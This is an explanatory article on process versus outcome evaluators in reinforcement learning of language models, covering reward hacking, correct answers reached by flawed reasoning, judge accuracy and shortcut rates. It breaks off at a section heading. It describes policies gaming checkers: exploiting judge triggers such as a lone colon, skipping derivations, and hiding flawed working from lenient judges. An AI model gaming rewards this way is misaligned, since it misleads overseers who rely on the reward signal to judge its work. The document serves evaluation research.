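# Disagreement between process and outcome evaluators as a warning signal

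## What process and outcome evaluators are, and what their disagreement can mean

Researchers judge the work of an AI system in two ways. An outcome evaluator checks only the result, by comparing the final answer with an answer key, running unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should), or inspecting a database after an agent has finished with it. A process evaluator checks how the system reached the result. It may be a model that scores each step, a language model that reads the whole solution, or a person. When the two evaluators disagree, one may have found a problem or a merit that the other cannot detect, or one may be wrong.

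A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, shows how the two evaluators differ. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 12. An outcome evaluator checks only that answer. A process evaluator checks the working: two masks on each of three outings make six a day, and two days make twelve. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution that reaches 12 but contains the statement "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". That solution passes a check of the answer, but a careful reader would reject it. A pupil could also get 12 by multiplying every number in the question, a method that fails on other problems.

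### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The verdicts matter most when they feed back into training. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that the training changes, and a rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. Each rollout earns a reward, a number that tells the training algorithm whether to make such attempts more or less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where a program checks the result and gives the reward. The policy then maximises the average of

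$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

where v is the program's verdict on response y to prompt x, and the KL term is a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. The method is cheap and needs no human annotation. It now underpins most open reasoning models, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of what happens when the checking program errs.

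A common training algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of G rollouts on the same question and scores each one against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The quantity A is the advantage. Suppose the policy tries the mask problem eight times and two rollouts end in 12. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. If all eight ended in 12, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no learning signal. In the outcome version of GRPO, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If one of the two successes came from multiplying all the numbers in the problem, each token of that bad reasoning is reinforced as much as each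 token of the good solution. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts wrongly.

A process reward model (PRM) gives finer feedback by scoring each reasoning step in light of the problem and the steps before it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version of GRPO, which normalises the step scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. A PRM has to learn from labelled steps, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels can mean either that a step is correct in itself or that it is likely to lead to the right final answer. If a PRM learned from labels of likely success, its standard is based on the outcome evaluator's, so its agreement with that evaluator is less informative.

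Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which separates the proxy reward (the score used in training) from the true reward (the score the designers would give if they could judge perfectly). This definition is stricter than the everyday one because it requires that optimising the proxy lead to poor true performance. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Any useful proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, but whether a given policy learns to do so in training is an empirical question.

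What counts as the true reward is a choice. The pupil who multiplied everything earned the approval if the true reward stands for a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi note that the same approval is a false positive if it stands for sound reasoning. The term "false positive" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which evaluator gave the wrong approval and what standard the approval was judged against.

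### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways, then measured the final-answer error, which is the share of final answers that are wrong, and the trace error, which is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. To measure trace error, human annotators read 200 right-answer solutions from each model. The study lowered the best trace error from 14.0% to 3.4% and the best final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7%.

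These figures are only a rough measure of the gain from process feedback, though people often cite them as that gain. The 14.0% belongs to a much larger model, PaLM-540B, working from a few examples in its prompt. The 3.4% model first imitated human-written solutions, which is process feedback, but its reinforcement learning then used a reward model whose training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. The version with a PRM had a rate of 3.8%. Depending on whether one annotator or both had to see an error, the 3.4% result ranges from 0.0% to 6.8% and the 3.8% result from 0.5% to 7.1%, so they don't show a clear difference between the two versions.

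Two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model provide a cleaner contrast. The version trained on final-answer correctness alone had a trace error of 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the version trained to imitate human solutions, though the ranges around both numbers are wide. Their final-answer errors were nearly equal, at 23.5% and 22.3%, so an answer check would hardly have distinguished them.

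Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-supervised reward model agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the outcome labels it was trained to predict on only 77%. They suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. The model was trained on outcome labels but behaved as a process evaluator, which may explain why the best model's steps were so sound. The researchers warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to a right answer. In other domains, misbehaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, manipulating users may well raise their reported satisfaction.

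Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) continued the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using a stronger base model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the competition-mathematics dataset MATH. They trained a PRM on about 800,000 solution steps that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. The PRM scores a whole solution by the estimated probability that every step is correct, calculated as the product of the step probabilities. To test it, they had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem, used a reward model to pick one, and checked the answer. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, ahead of an outcome-trained reward model and a majority vote among the solutions. On questions from recent school-leaving and competition exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. This is strong evidence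 about choosing among finished solutions, but the study did not train a policy against the PRM, so it does not show what happens when a policy does so and learns the PRM's weaknesses.

The same project also used disagreement to choose which solutions to label. Because step labels are expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. If the answer check was right, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers, a similar selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. The opposite mismatch, a right answer reached by bad reasoning, caused problems when only final answers were checked. Such solutions received positive labels, and reward models trained on those labels chose worse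 solutions than reward models whose outcome labels came from the large PRM. Lightman and colleagues add that this weakness of answer checking may be greater on MATH than elsewhere.

### The four combinations of verdicts

With two evaluators and two possible verdicts from each, a rollout falls into one of four cells. The mask problem can fill them all.

| | Process evaluator approves | Process evaluator rejects |
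|---|---|---|
| **Outcome evaluator approves** | Both approve: six masks a day, so 12 in two days | Outcome-only pass: multiplies every number in the question, gets 12 |
| **Outcome evaluator rejects** | Process-only pass: sound steps, but the solution ends in "a dozen" and the checker looks for "12" | Both reject: adds the numbers, gets 7 |

When only the outcome evaluator passes a response, there are at least five possible explanations. One is that the policy was lucky, which is more likely when there are fewer answers to choose from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two tasks. On MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. When models had to say which of two responses was better, which random guessing would get right half the time, they often chose correctly but supported the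 choice with a flawed critique.

The policy may also have memorised the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has been trained on a problem so often can produce the right answer even if its written steps are wrong.

Reward hacking can look the same as luck in any one solution, but it recurs because the policy has found a way to get approval without doing the work, and training makes that way more common. The process evaluator may instead be at fault, if it fails to recognize a valid but unusual method and rejects it. Lastly, the answer key or the tests may be too weak. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes wrong programs that pass a deployed set of unit tests and read as honest attempts at the task. The policy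 is not gaming the tests in these cases, and the process evaluator is right to object.

A solution can pass the process evaluator but fail the outcome evaluator for several reasons. The process evaluator may have missed an error, as in the solutions that Lightman and colleagues sent to their labellers. If its scores are part of the reward, the policy may have learned to write steps that score highly without being correct. The policy may have reproduced a correct solution to a slightly different problem, so that every step looks familiar but the answer is to another question. It may have reasoned well but hit the length limit before stating an answer. The answer check may also be at fault, either because the key is wrong or because the program does not treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal.

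A single disagreement rarely shows which of these explanations is right, but easy follow-up checks can narrow them down. Rerunning the policy on the same problem exposes luck, since a lucky guess should not keep recurring. Changing the numbers in the problem exposes a memorised answer. Using a second, independently written answer key or test set exposes faults in the first. A blind spot in the process evaluator takes the most effort to find, because somebody competent has to read the steps.

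### When both evaluators approve

Agreement between the two evaluators is reassuring only to the extent that one can fail without the other. If each approves 10% of bad solutions and their errors are independent, both will approve only 1% of them. But if they make the same errors, both will approve the same 10%, and the second evaluator will catch nothing the first one missed.

Process and outcome evaluators can easily share blind spots. Uesato and colleagues' annotators could see GSM8K's own solution while marking steps, and Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the official final answer. This helps people who are confused about a problem, but it also means that a mistake in the key can carry over into the step labels and then into the PRM, which will then agree with the faulty key. Language models used as judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In one test that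 Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Training can make matters worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training and often settle on common blind spots instead of removing them. Any such pair of evaluators is also limited because the process evaluator reads the steps the model wrote down, which, as Uesato and colleagues caution, may not be the computation that produced the answer. A low rate of disagreement at the end of training is therefore equally consistent with an honest policy and with one that has learned to satisfy both evaluators.

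### Random and exploitable errors

The harm from an evaluator's mistake depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause that mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given the true verdict, it does not depend on the question or the response, and systematic otherwise.

Random errors are fairly easy to analyse. Let a checker approve wrong answers at the rate ρ⁺ and reject right ones at the rate ρ⁻, and let r\* be the true verdict, 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi write the average reward as

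$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant ρ⁺ drops out and the ordinary learning signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With errors of 20% in each direction, J is 0.6, so the signal is weaker but still favors right answers. Random errors therefore mostly slow training down, although they can also lower the final accuracy under a fixed training budget or a KL penalty. If J is zero the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative it learns to favor wrong answers.

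This analysis fails for systematic errors, because the error rates change during training. For example, some language-model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. If a policy happens to produce such a trigger, it earns a reward, GRPO makes the trigger more frequent, and the judge's false positive rate rises. A rate measured before training therefore poorly predicts the damage. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

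Many systematic errors never get that far. Gupta and Joshi report that weak tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, inflated the training reward while accuracy on separate problems stayed the same. They also report that the amount of wrongly approved code did not grow over 800 training steps. The errors were specific to particular exercises, and the policy did not turn them into a general strategy. Systematic false negatives instead reward the policy for avoiding whatever triggers the wrong rejection. When Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject every answer in English, one of their models learned to answer in Chinese.

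### One rollout, many rollouts, and a growing gap

Disagreement can appear in a single rollout, in the rate across many rollouts, or in a gap that changes during training. How much a single disagreement tells us depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a judge reads the steps of 1,000 solutions with correct answers and, to use invented rates, catches 70% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If 26% of the solutions are flawed, about 71% of the flagged ones are actually flawed. If 8% are flawed, that falls to about 38%. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports flawed shares close to 26% and 8% when Claude models audited correct answers from a mathematics model before and after GRPO training, respectively.

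| Of 1,000 correct answers | 26% flawed | 8% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions the judge flags | 182 of 260 | 56 of 80 |
| Sound solutions the judge flags | 74 of 740 | 92 of 920 |
| All flags | 256 | 148 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 38% |

The judge is equally good in both columns. In the second, most of its flags are false alarms, so discarding every flagged solution would remove 92 sound ones and only 56 flawed ones. Problem difficulty has a similar effect. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of solutions with annotated errors, the share of right answers with a faulty step runs from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH. With the same invented judge, about 20% of flags would be right on GSM8K and about 88% on Omni-MATH.

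Rates over many rollouts are more forgiving. In the example the share of flagged solutions falls only from 25.6% to 14.8%, which understates the real improvement from 26% to 8%. But if one knows that the judge catches a share s of flawed solutions and flags a share f of sound ones, the flawed share p follows from the flagged share q:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.1, a flagged share of 0.148 corresponds to a true share of 0.08. So a judge can be too unreliable to condemn any one solution and still measure the quality of a whole batch well. But someone has to estimate s and f by carefully reading solutions like those in the batch.

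A gap that widens during training provides more evidence about its cause. If the outcome evaluator approves more and more rollouts while the process evaluator's approvals stall, an exploitable error is a natural explanation, since luck or a fixed mistake in the answer key would not explain steady growth. However, the process evaluator may also have become less accurate, even if no one modified it. Gupta and Joshi report that a PRM trained beforehand loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds. They also cite a verifier, working without an answer key, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. If a process evaluator declined in this way, the disagreement would shrink without any improvement in the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring an evaluator's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and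 end of training.

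## Correct mathematical answers reached by flawed reasoning

Outcome-only passes are easiest to study in mathematics, because an answer key is enough to check the result and a competent reader can usually check the reasoning. A flawed success is a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked why language models produce flawed successes and whether a different reward would reduce them.

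The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two American school competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways that flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training read the solutions, revised the list and settled on six types.

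| Type of flawed success | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution happens to be x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the two sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line writes the correct x = 73 |
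| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest triangle happens to be |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value |

One solution can contain several types of flaw. One problem in the study is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a given equation. The model tries two guesses, finds that each leads to a contradiction, and then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, which is a miracle step. It checks the pair only for n = 1 but declares it valid for every n. While arguing that no other pair works, it also calculates f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, but this mistake doesn't change the answer.

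Some of these faults are more worrying than others because outcome-only training can reinforce them. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind from older open models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still correctly answered 3. Arithmetic this bad gives wrong answers on most problems, so a reward for right answers will tend to remove it. Llama-3.1-70B responded to an AIME problem with seven headings for calculations it never did, then gave the correct answer, 245. Skipping the work earns the reward whenever the model can get the answer some other way, so outcome-only training can reinforce it. In the terms of the previous section, it is an exploitable error of the answer check.

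### Where the answer in a miracle step comes from

To measure how often the model could produce the right answer before reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it output only a final answer. They used beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable outputs as it builds them, to list 64 candidate answers to each problem. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other types of flawed success.

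AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model clearly has some access to the answers without written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think memorization is a significant part of the explanation. In their account, the problem and its answer were in the pretraining data, and the model jumps to the answer when it cannot reconstruct the derivation.

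The paper also argues against two other explanations. The problems are not easy for this model, which solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones on the first attempt. A narrow range of answers would not explain the result either, since OlympiadBench answers include formulas, intervals and functions, and the model recalls them about as often as AIME answers.

Rough estimation is harder to dismiss. One of the AIME problems asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates include 1012, 1518, 675, 506, 809 and 810. Almost all are close to simple fractions of 2024: a half, three quarters, a third, a quarter and two fifths. A model could produce that list by guessing that the answer is a simple fraction of 2024, without remembering anything.

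The gap between 83% and 63% does not establish that miracle steps come from memorisation. By definition, the written derivation does not supply the answer in a miracle step, so one would expect such answers to be more available without a derivation, whether they come from memory or estimation. The category also has only 21 labelled cases, and Mang and colleagues describe the link to memorisation as correlational.

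Running the same probe on problems written after the model's training would be a better test, because memory could not help there. Other tests for memorisation have false alarms of their own. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines the test from the previous section in which a model sees the start of a problem and has to supply the rest. With only the last 20% hidden, models completed problems from AIME 2026 word for word in 6.2% of cases, although they could not have seen them. With 40% or more hidden, they never did. The ending of a mathematics problem is often short and predictable, so a model can sometimes supply it without having read it before. (A later section covers another approach, which cuts the model's reasoning short to see when it already has the answer.)

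### What more attempts add

Flawed successes distort one common measure of ability more than others. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts ends in the right answer. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Lucky guesses can raise Pass@N substantially when N is large. A program that answered AIME problems with random integers from 0 to 999 would be correct with probability 0.001 on each attempt, so its expected Pass@1024 would be about 64%.

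Mang and colleagues therefore also report Verified Pass@N, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and Gemini 2.5 Pro finds no errors in the reasoning. On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model's standard Pass@N score kept rising with more attempts. Its verified score was much lower and had nearly levelled off by 64 attempts.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found a similar gap with people as the process evaluators. They gave Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models up to 256 attempts per problem, used a reward model to choose one solution, and had annotators read it. More attempts raised accuracy according to both the answer key and the annotators, but the gap between the two persisted. Several search methods, including some that use a PRM to choose each step, did not close it.

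The gap was wider for Pass@N than for this choose-one method, since Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any attempt reaches the right answer. Researchers often treat Pass@N as a ceiling, the score a model would reach if its best attempt were always selected. Wang, Yang and colleagues' result suggests that the real ceiling is lower, because on some problems none of the model's attempts is sound. The same problem affects models that learn from their own correct answers, unless someone first filters out those reached by flawed reasoning.

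### How well judges find flawed successes

A verified score depends on the judge's accuracy, so Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 solutions with correct answers. They report an F1 score of 0.90, which combines precision (the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds).

The 0.90 measures how well Gemini recognises sound solutions. Its F1 for detecting flawed ones is 0.85. Gemini caught 295 of the 304 flawed successes that the annotators found, or 97%, but it also flagged 93 solutions that they had accepted, so about 76% of its flags were right. Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations", which is hard to reconcile with 93 of them among 388 flags.

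Gemini's wrong approvals are rarer than its wrong rejections, but they matter more for Verified Pass@N. With 1,024 attempts, wrongly rejecting a sound solution does little harm, since another sound one will probably be approved. But the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with the number of flawed successes. Gemini approved 9 of the 304 flawed successes, about 3%. If its mistakes were independent, a problem with 30 flawed successes and no sound solution would have roughly a 60% chance of counting as verified. So Verified Pass@1024 is probably somewhat too high, even though Gemini is strict about individual solutions.

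Using Gemini to judge every rollout in training would be expensive, so Mang and colleagues built a cheaper process evaluator, the rubric reward model (RRM). Gemini first wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. The scheme had to be fair to any valid method and to require things that flawed solutions with correct answers often lack, such as a check that a divisor is not zero or an explicit link between steps. Gemini then used the schemes to mark sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict those marks. When people checked 1,320 of Gemini's marks, they found 12 too high and 7 too low.

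Mang and colleagues compared the RRM with two models of modest size: ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing PRM, and Qwen3-4B with a prompt that described the six types of fault.

| Detector | What it receives | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward model | The solution and a marking scheme for the problem | 0.693 |
| Prompted verifier | The solution and a description of the six fault types | 0.549 |
| Process reward model | The solution, which it scores step by step | 0.381 |

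The RRM's advantage may come from the marking schemes or from having learned from a much stronger model. Mang and colleagues did not separate the two, which they list as a limitation. The RRM also does not reliably filter out flawed solutions, since 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 were flawed.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of judges, a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Eighteen experts labelled the solutions for both the answer and the derivation. About 17% were correct answers reached by flawed reasoning, labelled "lucky guesses" in the benchmark. The paper's example uses the formula for a circle's circumference, 2πr, to find the area of a circle of radius 2. It gets the correct answer, 4π, because the two formulas give the same value at that radius.

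| Verifier | Accuracy on all of PRIME | Accuracy on lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% |

CompassVerifier is designed to compare answers, so its failure on lucky guesses is unsurprising, but an overall accuracy of 73% can hide that failure. The general models' scores need careful interpretation because Wang, Guo and colleagues made the benchmark deliberately difficult. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge each candidate solution eight times and kept only the solutions on which its judgments differed. This selection partly explains the model's score of 45.9%, and it means that the 17% is not an estimate of how often lucky guesses occur in ordinary work.

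The prompt given to the general models instructs the judge to presume that the working is correct, and to accept it by default if the solution contains no working. This is a weakness for training, because a policy trained against that judge could learn to hide a flawed derivation by leaving it out.

### Training on rubric scores

Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model again, replacing the answer-check reward with the RRM's score. Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from 8 problems to about 19. The gap between the standard and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. The rubric-trained model also did better on the other three benchmarks.

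The mix of faults also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Harmless slips (the "outcome irrelevance" type) rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more places for small mistakes. In one of their examples, the task is to find where a point started, given its position after six rounds of the same sequence of reflections and shifts. The outcome-trained model miscounts and undoes the sequence only twice, but still gets the right point because every two rounds return a point to its original place. The rubric-trained model correctly uses this property to solve the problem, then miscopies a coordinate in an unnecessary final check.

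That is a real improvement, but the counts probably overstate it. They exclude correct answers with flawed reasoning if Gemini had given them full marks under the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have fixed those. The excluded cases are the flaws the RRM is most likely to miss, and a policy trained on its scores would be expected to drift toward them.

The human labels give more modest results. Annotators read both models' correct answers to the same set of problems, with four attempts at each problem.

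| | Outcome-trained | Rubric-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to annotators | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, according to annotators | 152 | 153 |
| Flawed share | 38% | 33% |

Rubric training added about 50 sound solutions but did not change the number of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. The policy got better at mathematics and the flaws became less severe, but its correct answers were only slightly more trustworthy than before.

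Wang, Guo and colleagues added a process evaluator to the answer check, rewarding a rollout only if GPT-OSS-120B approved both the answer and the derivation. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score over seven benchmarks from 43.2% to 47.1%, and its AIME 2024 score from 28.9% to 37.1%. On one benchmark, SuperGPQA, the score fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. These scores measure final answers, so they show that penalising correct answers reached by flawed reasoning can help a model find right answers, but not whether its derivations became sounder.

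### How common flawed successes are

Larger models produce flawed successes too. Mang and colleagues assembled 32 problems that their 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They gave each problem once to four leading models of 2025 and had people read the solutions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because these problems invite flawed successes, the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The annotators add that o4-mini's rate may be too high because its solutions were so terse. Many of the faults were gaps in rigour. For example, in a geometry problem with four points on a line, all the models overlooked some of the possible orders of the points.

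All this seems to conflict with *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which found that correct answers reached by flawed reasoning are very rare on MATH-500 and common only in two-way preference judgements. In those judgements, the critique behind a correct choice was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. In one case, a model correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution, but it did so because that account was better structured, and it called both factually correct. The human critic had preferred the same account because the other contained errors.

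The paper's explanation is the number of possible answers, and simple arithmetic shows how far that goes. Suppose a model solves a share c of problems soundly and on the rest picks at random among k answers. The flawed share of its right answers is then

$$\frac{1-c}{ck+1-c}$$

With two possible answers and c = 0.5, this is 33%, in the middle of the range reported for preference judgements. With the 1,000 possible answers of an AIME problem and c = 0.2, it is 0.4%. Guessing can therefore account for the difference between preference judgements and MATH-500, but not for the flaws that Mang and colleagues' annotators found in 41% of the AIME solutions they read. On hard mathematics, correct answers with flawed reasoning must come mostly from something better than blind guessing, such as memory, estimation, spotting a pattern, or a mostly good argument with a gap.

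Difficulty explains much of the rest. The table below combines the right answers of Mang and colleagues' two trained models.

| Benchmark | Right answers read | Annotators found flawed | Gemini flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |

Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that, for a given model, the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an older manual study of 455 very hard problems, taken from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists, in which only 12.5% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o1 came with fully correct reasoning.

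Newer models also take shortcuts more often on harder problems. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that reach an answer by a shortcut, such as numerical search or recalling a formula, instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. In mathematics, their panel of three model judges found shortcuts in 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 41.3% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. These are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones. The easy problems came from the two lowest difficulty levels of MATH-500, so the 0.5% figure is consistent with the very low rate in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.

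How often right answers rest on flawed reasoning also depends on the model. On the harder mathematics, physics and chemistry problems combined, Ren and colleagues classified 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers as shortcuts, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of those from the much weaker GPT-4.1. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts. Claude Opus did too until version 4.8, which took them in 35.2% of its solutions on a fixed set of problems, up from 20.4% for version 4.7. Model size alone is a poor predictor of flawed reasoning. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests on AIME, Llama-3.1-70B had a higher flawed share than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a far smaller model specialised in mathematics.

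Difficulty and the model don't fully explain why the two studies disagree about MATH-500. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge there, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found almost no flawed successes, while Mang and colleagues' judge flagged 30% of right answers. Mang and colleagues' small models probably did reason worse, since their annotators also found 14% flawed. But the instructions differed too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini compared each solution with a reference solution to decide whether its process was valid. Mang and colleagues gave it the right answer and a list of six faults and asked for any errors or imprecise points, which will lead a judge to find more flaws.

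### What counts as flawed

A study of physics shows most clearly how much the rate depends on the definition of flawed reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists and language models looked for the first false statement in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained an error, but the argument for the answer depended on the error in only two (1%). One of the two was about whether one of a violin's frequencies goes up or down when a mute is fitted to its bridge. The model correctly answered that it goes down, but its reason was that the amplitude falls, when the actual reason is that the mute adds mass. In the other 22 solutions, the model later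 corrected the error, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't affect the answer.

Judges may agree more easily when they have to separate flaws that the answer depends on from flaws that it doesn't. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sort 239 AIME solutions with correct answers on this basis. The two judges agreed on 228, although they may share blind spots.

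A solution can take a shortcut without containing any false step. When Ren and colleagues used an ordinary step checker to detect shortcuts, it passed about 15% of them and flagged 53% of the solutions without shortcuts for small slips. Only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained shortcuts. The researchers' own panel of judges agreed with experts on about 75% of solutions but missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed, so the researchers regard their reported shortcut rates as lower bounds.

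Some of Ren and colleagues' classifications are debatable, however. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The researchers count this as a shortcut that replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer is right. The model's reasoning was sound, even though it avoided the skill the problem was meant to test.

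An experiment with the prompt gives better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. Ren and colleagues told three models to show a planned derivation before solving, to mark which key steps they had derived and which they had guessed, and to abstain if they could not solve the problem rigorously. On hard mathematics problems, the share of right answers fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, while the share that were both right and free of shortcuts barely changed, from 41.8% to 40.6%. The models abstained on 27.7% of problems. Most of the lost right answers, then, were ones the models could not derive when asked to. However, the same expert labels shaped both the prompt and the judges, so both may reflect the experts' idea of a proper solution.

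### Showing the judge the answer

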